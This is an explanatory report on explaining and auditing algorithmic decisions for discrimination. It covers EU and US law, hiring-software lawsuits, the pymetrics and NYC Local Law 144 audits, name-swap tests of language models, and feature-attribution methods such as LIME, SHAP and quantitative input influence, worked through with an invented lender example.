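Article 86 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a general right to explanation. It covers high-risk AI systems in most of the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. An affected person who believes a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights is entitled to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so a bank could not avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

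The Act's preamble presents this right as a basis for people to exercise their other rights. The Act addresses discrimination more directly in its reasons for classing credit and recruitment systems as high-risk, and in its rules on data. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, note that the Act sets obligations without concrete technical requirements. It does not specify which explanation method a deployer should use.

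In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the AI Omnibus, a separate measure from the proposed GDPR changes. For the systems listed in Annex III, the position in December 2026 is:

| Provision | What it does | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | Deployer must explain a decision to the affected person | In application, but probably without effect yet |
| Article 13 | Provider must make the system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
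| Article 10 | Provider must examine its data for bias and act on it | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Article 4a | Providers and deployers may use sensitive data to find and correct bias | In application |

Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, postpones the sections that classify systems as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not change the date when the Act began to apply generally, 2 August 2026.

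Article 111, which was also amended, supports the same reading because it exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. On that wording, a private bank does not have to give explanations under Article 86 for the scoring system it uses today, and it may not have to after December 2027 either if the design stays the same. Neither amendment mentions Article 86, so a court could still disagree.

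Correcting bias requires data on protected attributes, as in Cofone's paradox, but the GDPR restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. Article 4a allows a company to use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The company must also secure the data, record why it needed them and delete them once it has corrected the bias. No other party may have access to the data, which could make work difficult for outside auditors.

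Before the Omnibus, only providers of high-risk systems had this permission. It now also covers deployers and other AI systems, but does not require them to look for bias. A lender in the EU may therefore already use data on ethnic origin to test its model, although the AI Act's duty on providers to examine their data for bias does not take effect for another year.

### Federal moves against disparate impact

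In the United States, by contrast, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 in April 2025, which told federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact rules. The administration argues that fear of disparate-impact liability pushes businesses to consider race and balance their numbers, which it regards as itself discrimination.

In credit, the CFPB's final rule of 22 April 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and declared that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability (*12 CFR Part 1002*). The test had been in the regulation since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

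The CFPB argues from the wording of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" the protected attributes and does not explicitly mention effects. Its opponents point to five decades in which regulators and courts accepted the effects test. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. Applicants can still sue lenders under ECOA, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

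Lenders still have to send letters giving their reasons, a duty that is not among the rule's main changes. But the same regulation no longer counts a disparity like the invented lender's as discrimination unless somebody intended it.

Employment law is almost the reverse of credit law. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination, so an agency cannot remove it. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can stop pursuing such cases, and in September 2025 it told its staff to close pending charges based only on disparate impact. Workers can still sue, though rejected job applicants may have little evidence because no federal law gives them a general right to reasons like the one in ECOA.

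### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI discrimination in 2024. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and to give anyone who received an adverse decision the principal reasons for it. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that drops the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for risk programmes and impact assessments, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains.

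The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education, health care and public services. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the company using the tool must send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. It must also tell her how to find out which kinds of personal data the tool used and where that data came from. She can have factual errors in her data corrected and ask for a human review, which the company must offer only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

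That list does not include the principal reasons. The law requires the human reviewer to have enough information to understand the main factors behind the tool's output, but it does not entitle the rejected person to that information. The attorney general may fill part of this gap, since the law instructs him to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on what the notices must contain.

The new duties start the same day, so nobody can rely on them in December 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay them further. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

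Colorado has given up on requiring companies to look for algorithmic discrimination in advance, but its ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies. The new law confirms that both the company that uses a tool and the company that developed it can be liable under anti-discrimination law. Neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination.

### Two lawsuits over hiring software

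Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's hiring platform, and every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. Mobley is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, he alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies the allegation.

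In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed Mobley's disparate-impact claims to go ahead but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. It accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as he alleged, they had given it the job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary permission for the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. The court did not decide in either ruling whether the tools discriminate.

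Mobley had no statement of reasons, but he inferred from the number and speed of his rejections that software was screening him out, and the court treated this as enough to start a case. If the law had recognised only disparate treatment, these facts would not have been enough.

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, is about secrecy rather than discrimination. Two job applicants allege that Eightfold collects information about candidates and gives employers a score from 0 to 5 for how well each candidate fits a job. They argue that these scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law governing credit files and background checks. If they are right, an employer would have to show a candidate the report before rejecting her because of it, and she would have a right to dispute mistakes. Eightfold disputes the allegations and has said it uses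 data that candidates share or its customers provide.

If the applicants win, US job candidates will gain something like the access borrowers already have to their credit files. They will see their data and perhaps their score, but will not necessarily learn why the score was low or whether older candidates or women tend to score lower.

### Reasons without disparate impact

Suppose a federal regulator reads the invented lender's letters and notices the postcode rule. Under the old effects test, it could have compared approvals in the two groups and required the lender to justify the rule. Even if the lender had a justification, the regulator could have asked whether approving people on income alone would serve the business as well. Under the new Regulation B, the letters still show that the lender used postcode, but the regulator has no ground for demanding a justification or asking about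 alternatives unless it suspects that somebody chose postcode to exclude group B.

Even in these conditions, reasons let people correct wrong data and make deliberate discrimination harder to hide. They can also provide leads about possible proxies to others who may still rely on disparate impact, such as private plaintiffs and states like Massachusetts. But such leads are of little use without outcome figures for each group, which a duty to give reasons does not produce. New York City's law on hiring software requires bias audits, which are meant to produce those figures.

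An explanation is more useful to a person in the EU, because equality law there still forbids indirect discrimination, roughly what Americans call disparate impact. A refusal to explain can also support a claim. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), a job applicant suspected that an employer had rejected her because of her sex, age and ethnic origin. The Court of Justice held that equality law did not entitle her to see the file on the person hired, but that a court could consider the employer's refusal to disclose anything when deciding whether to presume discrimination.

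## Testing outcomes for discrimination without explaining the model

An outcome audit compares a system's decisions across groups without looking at how the system reached them. The auditor needs to know only what decision each person received and which group they belong to. An audit can therefore test a model that is secret or too complicated to explain.

### The four-fifths rule and the z-test

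Under US employment guidelines, a gap between groups counts as a sign of discrimination only if it is large and hard to attribute to chance.

The impact ratio measures the size of the gap. For the invented lender, it is 0.42/0.60, or 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, which goes back to federal guidelines of 1978, a gap counts as large when the ratio is below 0.80. A low ratio can lead to an investigation, but it does not prove that anyone broke the law.

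The two-sample z-test deals with chance. It starts by supposing that both groups really had the same probability of approval. The best estimate of that probability is the pooled rate, p, which for the lender is (60 + 42)/200 = 0.51. If s_A and s_B are the two groups' selection rates, and n_A and n_B their numbers of applicants, the test divides the observed gap by the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce:

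z = (s_A − s_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

z = 0.18 / √(0.51 × 0.49 × 0.02) ≈ 2.55

If the groups really had equal chances, z would be above 1.96 or below -1.96 only about 5% of the time. The lender's gap meets both conditions, and the guidelines' term for such a gap is adverse impact. Federal agencies have stopped pursuing cases that rest only on gaps like this, but private plaintiffs and some states still pursue them.

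A gap can meet one condition without the other. If the lender had only 50 applicants in each group and its approval rates were unchanged, the ratio would still be 0.70, but z would fall to 1.80. If it had 10,000 in each group and approved 60% and 57%, z would be about 4.3, but the ratio would be 0.95. Requiring both conditions protects small organisations from accusations based on chance and large ones from accusations over trivial differences. However, a small employer can discriminate for a long time before the gap in its figures meets both conditions.

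Another weakness of the ratio is that it compares approval rates rather than rejection rates. A lender that approved 98% of group A and 90% of group B would pass comfortably with a ratio of 0.92, even though it rejected people in group B five times as often.

### Four million job applications

The largest independent audit of a hiring system so far shows how much the results depend on which decisions the auditor groups together. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for employers. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but it could not veto their findings.

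Applicants to these positions played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the cutoff for a recommendation. On average, 41.8% of applications scored below the cutoff, and a hiring manager was unlikely to look at those again.

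When the researchers pooled all the positions, the system passed. It recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from white people, a ratio of 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar result. But the federal guidelines apply to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the test for every position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race.

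Running hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence to flag a position so that, on average, no more than 5% of the flagged positions are false alarms. The correction reduced the number of positions flagged for adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82. The table gives the corrected results.

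| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.87% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.82% |

Nearly 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of the 82 positions. If the models for those positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320. Adverse impact by sex was much rarer, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one.

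Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains how pooling results across jobs can hide a racial gap, using the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each kind of job. The tool recommends 80 Black and 60 white applicants for the warehouse jobs, and 40 Black and 60 white applicants for the finance jobs. Across both, it recommends 120 of the 200 applications from each group, so the ratio of the Black recommendation rate to the white rate is 1. For the finance jobs alone, the ratio is 0.67.

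The pymetrics data probably do not follow this pattern closely, since only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. More likely, many positions with small gaps diluted the large gaps in a smaller number of positions.

These results are more troubling because pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model before use. Outside researchers funded by the company had inspected seven models and confirmed that the training process included a constraint against adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues do not establish why this failed. One possible reason is that a developer can only balance a model on the people in its test data, who may differ from those who later apply for a particular job.

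About 62% of applicants in the audit did not identify themselves as belonging to any of the four groups. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact, because they could not count these applicants or test positions where too few people gave their race. That is reasonable for the totals, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction if people who state their race differ from those who don't. The data are also global, and only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, so some of the positions may fall outside the law whose standard the researchers applied. The researchers also had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted success at work, so they cannot rule out that employers could justify some of the gaps.

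The records also let the researchers follow individuals across employers. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If the decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. The researchers made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and again found more people rejected for every position they applied to than chance would produce. They attribute this to many employers relying on one vendor. In a large earlier experiment with invented applicants, rejection for every position was about as common as it would be if the decisions were independent.

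That comparison is weaker than it looks because the earlier experimenters invented applicants who were meant to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and employers who decide separately will still tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the people rejected everywhere would have been good at the jobs.

### New York City's Local Law 144

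Vendors rarely give researchers data like this, but New York City has tried to make such figures public by law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, an employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, according to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

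The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, though anyone suing under other anti-discrimination laws could use the ratio as evidence. Employers also have a good deal of freedom to decide whether the law applies to them, because that depends on how they use the tool. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

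*Null Compliance* (2024) reports what job seekers could find in the autumn of 2023, when 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer without a report might not use such a tool or might have decided that its tool was exempt. They call this situation "null compliance". They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

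Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that employers published were below 0.80, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But in a companion study, auditors said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fail that rule. Some also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The published ratios are therefore a poor guide to how common adverse impact is.

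Enforcement was weak at first. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the New York State Comptroller, who monitors public spending. DCWP had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The staff also made test complaints about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. DCWP agreed to most of the recommendations. By November 2026 it had a new commissioner, more staff and a research division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) was advising companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacted them.

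The calculation has flaws that better enforcement would not fix. The city's rules allow a vendor to pool data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the official example appears to merge all the data into one set of ratios. Pymetrics would have passed under that method. The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. *Null Compliance* found that 20% of the possible ratios were missing for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

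### Changing only the name

An investigator can run a paired test without an employer's records by submitting two applications that are identical except for one signal of a protected attribute, usually a name, and seeing whether the decisions differ. Economists developed the method to test human employers. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, and those with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

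*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) applied the method to language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. The three models in the study convert each document into a long list of numbers, and documents with similar content get similar numbers. An employer could use such a model to find the résumés most similar to a job description.

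The researchers took 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They put different first names at the top of each résumé, always with the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans. For each job description, they selected the 10% of résumés closest to it and tested whether each group's names appeared equally often. They did this for three models and nine occupations, for a total of 27 tests.

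White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. When race and sex were considered together, white men's names did better than Black men's in all 27 tests, but white women's names did better than white men's slightly more often than the reverse. Among Black names, women's did better than men's in 66.7% of the tests. Someone who looked only at the overall result for sex would not have guessed that Black men were the worst-off group.

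The researchers report that their result depended on how common the names were. They had chosen white names that were about 5.5 times as common in written text as the Black names, to reflect the make-up of the US population. When they repeated the tests with equally common names, the result reversed, and Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models may have been responding partly to how familiar a name was. The reason makes little practical difference to a Black applicant with an unusual name, who loses out either way, but it matters a great deal to a developer who wants to fix the problem and to a court that has to decide whether the model treats people differently because of race.

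The results also depend on the model. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 chatbot-style models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to candidates for real job advertisements. Each model evaluated 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name. Most pairs got the same answer for both candidates, so the evidence of discrimination comes from the pairs with different answers. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, answered yes for only the white candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names, larger than the 1.6-point gap in a recent experiment with big American employers.

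None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that the change comes from the later stages of training, in which developers shape how a model behaves, but they did not test this. They regard a preference in either direction as unfair. Their results mean that an audit of one model is little help in judging its successor. These findings do not overturn those of Wilson and Caliskan, who tested a different kind of model.

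A comparison between two names can also miss a bias that affects both. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added a version of each résumé with no name. A Gemini model rated one underqualified candidate's résumé lower with a name than without one. This was true for both men's and women's names, and for names that suggested a Black, Hispanic or white person.

Paired tests work best for finding disparate treatment, but they can easily miss a proxy. Suppose an investigator sent the invented lender pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of group A or group B. Both applications in each pair would get the same decision, because the lender gives no points for names, and the investigator would find nothing wrong. Changing the postcode would reveal the problem, but the investigator would first have to suspect postcodes. At pymetrics there was no name to change, because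 the models used only how people played the games.

### A gap without a cause

An impact ratio does not identify the cause of a gap. The income-only lender described earlier has the same ratio and the same z as the invented lender. Sarah Bana, who studied pymetrics with Bommasani and colleagues, stresses in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that their study contains no evidence about causes. She guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures appetite for risk by having players inflate balloons, and people who have been poor may treat risk differently. She also suspects that the models copied workforces that were not very diverse. The two explanations would call for different repairs, such as dropping a game or training the models on different employees.

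The health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019 is the best-known case in which researchers did find the cause. The four-fifths rule would have given a misleading result there. About 12% of the patients in the study were Black, but Black patients made up 17.7% of those whose scores were high enough for automatic entry to the extra-care programme. Black patients therefore had the higher selection rate, and the impact ratio for white patients was roughly 0.65. An auditor with only these figures might have concluded that the algorithm put white patients at a disadvantage.

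Obermeyer and colleagues had each patient's medical records and later costs as well as the decisions, so they could compare Black and white patients with the same score. The two groups had similar costs, so the algorithm was doing what its developer had designed it to do, but the Black patients were sicker. This gap came from using cost as the target, even though race was not one of the algorithm's inputs.

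Given that diagnosis, the researchers tried predicting something closer to illness. They trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the algorithm's developer on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

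Finding this out required knowing what the algorithm predicted and having a separate measure of what the hospitals wanted to know, but it did not require tracing how the algorithm combined its inputs. That separate measure is imperfect, since people who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses. Employers have no equivalent measure for the applicants they reject.

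## Measuring which inputs drive a decision

The invented lender and the income-only lender look identical in an outcome audit, but an auditor can tell them apart with feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to a decision or score. The auditor can use these numbers to check how much the protected attribute itself contributes, or to find the inputs that produce the gap between groups. The first check is common, but it can easily give false reassurance.

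### LIME

The two best-known attribution methods are LIME and SHAP. Both work on a black box, since the analyst only has to feed inputs to the model and record its outputs.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Their idea was that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply for cases close to a particular one. LIME fits a simple model to that neighbourhood:

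1. Describe the case as a list of parts, such as the words in a text.
2. Create thousands of variants by removing parts at random.
3. Run the original model on each variant and record the output.
4. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
5. Fit a weighted sum, using only a few of the parts, to the recorded outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The last step looks for the simple model g that makes this total as small as possible:

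Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

Here, z is a variant, f(z) is the original model's output for it, g(z) is the simple model's output, and π(z) is the variant's weight. Ribeiro and colleagues set π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the variant and the original case, and σ controls how wide the neighbourhood is.

The invented lender's score is already a weighted sum, so a line fitted this way would recover its weights of 2 and 3 points. But Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no weighted sum will faithfully describe a model that is highly non-linear even close to the case, although the analyst can measure how bad the fit is. The variants are also sampled at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that this makes the explanation uncertain.

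LIME can be very good at exposing a model that relies on something irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on held-out messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The held-out messages had the same pattern, so measuring accuracy on them did not reveal the problem.

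The word "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with atheism. A proxy is usually harder to recognise, because an input like postcode may plausibly be related to whether someone repays a loan.

### SHAP and the Shapley value

LIME leaves the analyst to choose the weights and the width of the neighbourhood by rule of thumb. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives a more principled choice from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. A member's Shapley value is the amount by which the earnings rise when that member joins the team, averaged over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time. The paper's method, SHAP, treats the inputs as the members and the model's output as the earnings.

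The attribution of input i is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of inputs.
- S is a set of inputs that does not include i, and |S| is how many it contains. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in a comparison population.
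- v(S ∪ {i}) is the same average once i has its actual value too.
- The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.

The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before input i. The second is the change from adding i to S.

The order in which inputs are added matters when they interact. Suppose a stricter lender approves only people with both a high income and a favoured postcode, who make up 51 of the 200 applicants, or 25.5%. One applicant has the income but not the postcode. If income is added first, her chance of approval rises from 25.5% to 51%, and adding her postcode then lowers it to zero. If postcode is added first, her chance drops straight to zero and income makes no difference. The averages over the two orders are +12.75 percentage points for income and −38.25 for postcode, which add up to the fall from 25.5% to zero.

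Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions from the inputs, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output. A missing input gets an attribution of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes more, that input's attribution does not go down.

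The number of sets doubles with every additional input, so a model with 20 inputs has more than a million. In practice, software estimates the Shapley values from a sample of these sets. Lundberg and Lee also found weights for LIME's fourth step that make the fitted coefficients equal to the Shapley values. They call this method Kernel SHAP.

### The lender's score, input by input

For a score that is a weighted sum of independent inputs, the formula becomes much simpler:

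φ_i = weight of i × (applicant's value of i − average value of i)

One applicant in group B has a high income but does not live in a favoured postcode. Of all 200 applicants, half have a high income and 51% live in a favoured postcode, so the average score is 2 × 0.50 + 3 × 0.51 = 2.53.

| | Her points | Average points | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 |
| Postcode | 0.00 | 1.53 | −1.53 |
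| Total | 2.00 | 2.53 | −0.53 |

The applicant's score starts at the average of 2.53, gains 1.00 for income, loses 1.53 for postcode and ends at 2.00, one point short of the pass mark. Apart from the signs, this is the same subtraction that US lenders use to choose the reasons for a rejection letter. Her group gets an attribution of zero because it is not an input.

The result depends on which output the analyst explains. The lender approves everyone in a favoured postcode and nobody else, so income never changes a decision. If the analyst explains the decision instead of the score, income gets zero and postcode gets −0.51. Telling a rejected applicant that her income had "helped" would be correct about her score but misleading about why she was rejected.

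### Splitting the gap between groups

Attributions for individuals can be averaged within each group. Since they always add up to the difference between a person's score and the overall average, the differences between the group averages must add up to the gap in mean scores:

gap = Σ (average φ_i in group A − average φ_i in group B)

The lender's mean score is 2.80 in group A and 2.26 in group B, a gap of 0.54. The average attribution for postcode is 3 × (0.60 − 0.51) = +0.27 in group A and 3 × (0.42 − 0.51) = −0.27 in group B. The average attribution for income is zero in both groups, so postcode accounts for the whole gap.

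This calculation finds the proxy that the check on the protected attribute misses. It also distinguishes the two lenders, because the whole gap would come from income for the income-only lender. The auditor still needs to know each applicant's group.

Closing a gap in scores can leave the gap in decisions unchanged. Suppose the lender added 0.54 points to the score of everyone in group B, so that both groups had a mean score of 2.80. An applicant in group B with a high income and the wrong postcode would have 2.54 points, still below the pass mark of 3, and the lender would still approve 60 people from group A and 42 from group B. An auditor should therefore also split the gap in approval rates by input. For the original lender, that gap is 0.18, and again all of it comes from postcode.

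Whether the lender may use postcode depends on whether postcode predicts repayment, whether the lender has a less discriminatory alternative, and which law applies. The decomposition does not settle this.

### Why a low attribution does not prove fairness

Deck and colleagues point out that a low attribution to a protected attribute is neither sufficient nor necessary for demographic parity. They criticise earlier work that treated a low attribution as a guarantee of parity.

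For the invented lender, group membership has an attribution of exactly zero, yet the approval rates are 60% and 42%, so a zero attribution is not sufficient to rule out unequal outcomes. Differing base rates can produce such a gap without any suspicious input. If more people in one group can afford to repay, an accurate model that ignores group membership will usually approve more of that group.

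Demographic parity does not require group membership to have an attribution of zero. Suppose the lender keeps its postcode rule but also approves 18 of the 29 people in group B who have a high income and the wrong postcode. It now approves 60 people from each group, which achieves demographic parity, but it uses group membership to do so, and that input would have an attribution above zero. In the United States, this would closely resemble disparate treatment. An attribution to a protected attribute is much better evidence about disparate treatment than about disparate impact.

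Using the attribute can also make decisions fairer, as in the earlier example of standardised college tests. Deck and colleagues also mention hate speech detection. People use different language to attack different groups, so a model that takes account of the targeted group can perform better and more fairly.

Averaging attributions can also hide the use of a protected attribute. If a model raises some women's scores because they are women and lowers others' for the same reason, the attributions to sex may average zero among women. Averaging the absolute values of the attributions avoids this.

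### The comparison population and correlated inputs

Every SHAP attribution is relative to a comparison population, which the analyst chooses. The same applicant in group B gets different explanations of the same score:

| Compared with | Starting score | Income | Postcode | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 2.53 | +1.00 | −1.53 | 2.00 |
| Group A | 2.80 | +1.00 | −1.80 | 2.00 |
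| Group B | 2.26 | +1.00 | −1.26 | 2.00 |
| Applicants who just passed | 3.00 | +2.00 | −3.00 | 2.00 |

All four are arithmetically correct. The choice among them matters most when someone is looking for discrimination. If an analyst compares each applicant with her own group, the attributions for every input average to zero within each group, and the gap of 0.54 disappears from the results.

Attributions also depend on how the method treats correlated inputs. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the output expected after learning the inputs in S, taking into account anything those inputs reveal about the others. They then suggest assuming that the inputs are independent, which makes the calculation easier. Suppose the lender records group membership as an input but gives no points for it. Under the independence assumption, its attribution is zero. Under the original definition, learning that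 the applicant belongs to group B lowers her expected score from 2.53 to 2.26, because fewer people in group B live in favoured postcodes. Averaging over all orders gives group membership an attribution of −0.135 and postcode −1.395, which add up to the earlier −1.53.

The version that assumes independence describes which inputs the model uses, while the original, conditional definition also covers what an input reveals about other inputs. An auditor who confused the two might accuse the lender of treating people differently by group when its model gives group no weight. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which the conditional version gave large attributions to completely irrelevant inputs.

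Correlation can also make an important input look minor. In *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, Baker and Xiang (2023) regard explainability as the foundation of fairness and every other part of responsible AI, but they warn about this problem with permutation importance. This method shuffles one input's values among the cases and measures how much worse the model performs. If two inputs are highly correlated, shuffling one may barely reduce performance because the model can still use the other. A lender's model that used both postcode and local house prices could seem to depend on neither.

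One remedy is to treat such inputs as a single group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs cannot represent some very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but attributions to groups can. An auditor could therefore ask how much of a gap comes from all the inputs related to location, though someone would still have to decide which inputs belong together.

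### Quantitative input influence

Some researchers have designed attribution methods with discrimination in mind. Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, let the analyst choose what to explain, including the gap between two groups' approval rates. The influence of input i is

influence of i = Q(actual data) − Q(data with i replaced at random)

where Q is the quantity of interest. Replacing an input at random means giving each person a value drawn from the whole population, which breaks its link with everything else about them.

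Datta and colleagues give the example of a moving company whose classifier approves 20% of female applicants. When an analyst randomises the gender recorded for the women, their approval rate stays the same. Randomising their weight-lifting ability raises the rate by 20%. The classifier therefore relies on lifting ability rather than gender, although the two are correlated. The company might be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity, but could hardly defend using gender.

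For the invented lender, Q is the gap between the two groups' approval rates, which is 0.18. Randomising postcode brings both rates to 51% on average and closes the gap, so postcode has an influence of 0.18. Randomising income changes neither rate, so income has an influence of 0.

Datta and colleagues tested the method on US census data. They trained classifiers to predict whether a person's income was above $50,000, each with and without gender as an input. In a logistic regression, a weighted-sum model, removing gender reduced its influence from 0.036 to zero but barely changed its correlation with the prediction, which went from 0.218 to 0.215. In one classifier that had gender as an input, marital status influenced the gap between men and women more than gender did.

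Datta and colleagues trained a classifier on a second dataset, a survey of young Americans, to predict whether someone had been arrested. The classifier's use of drug history narrowed the racial gap in its predictions, even though drug history was correlated with race and an auditor might have wanted to remove it for that reason. A correlation with a protected attribute is a reason to examine an input, but it does not show that the input increases the disparity.

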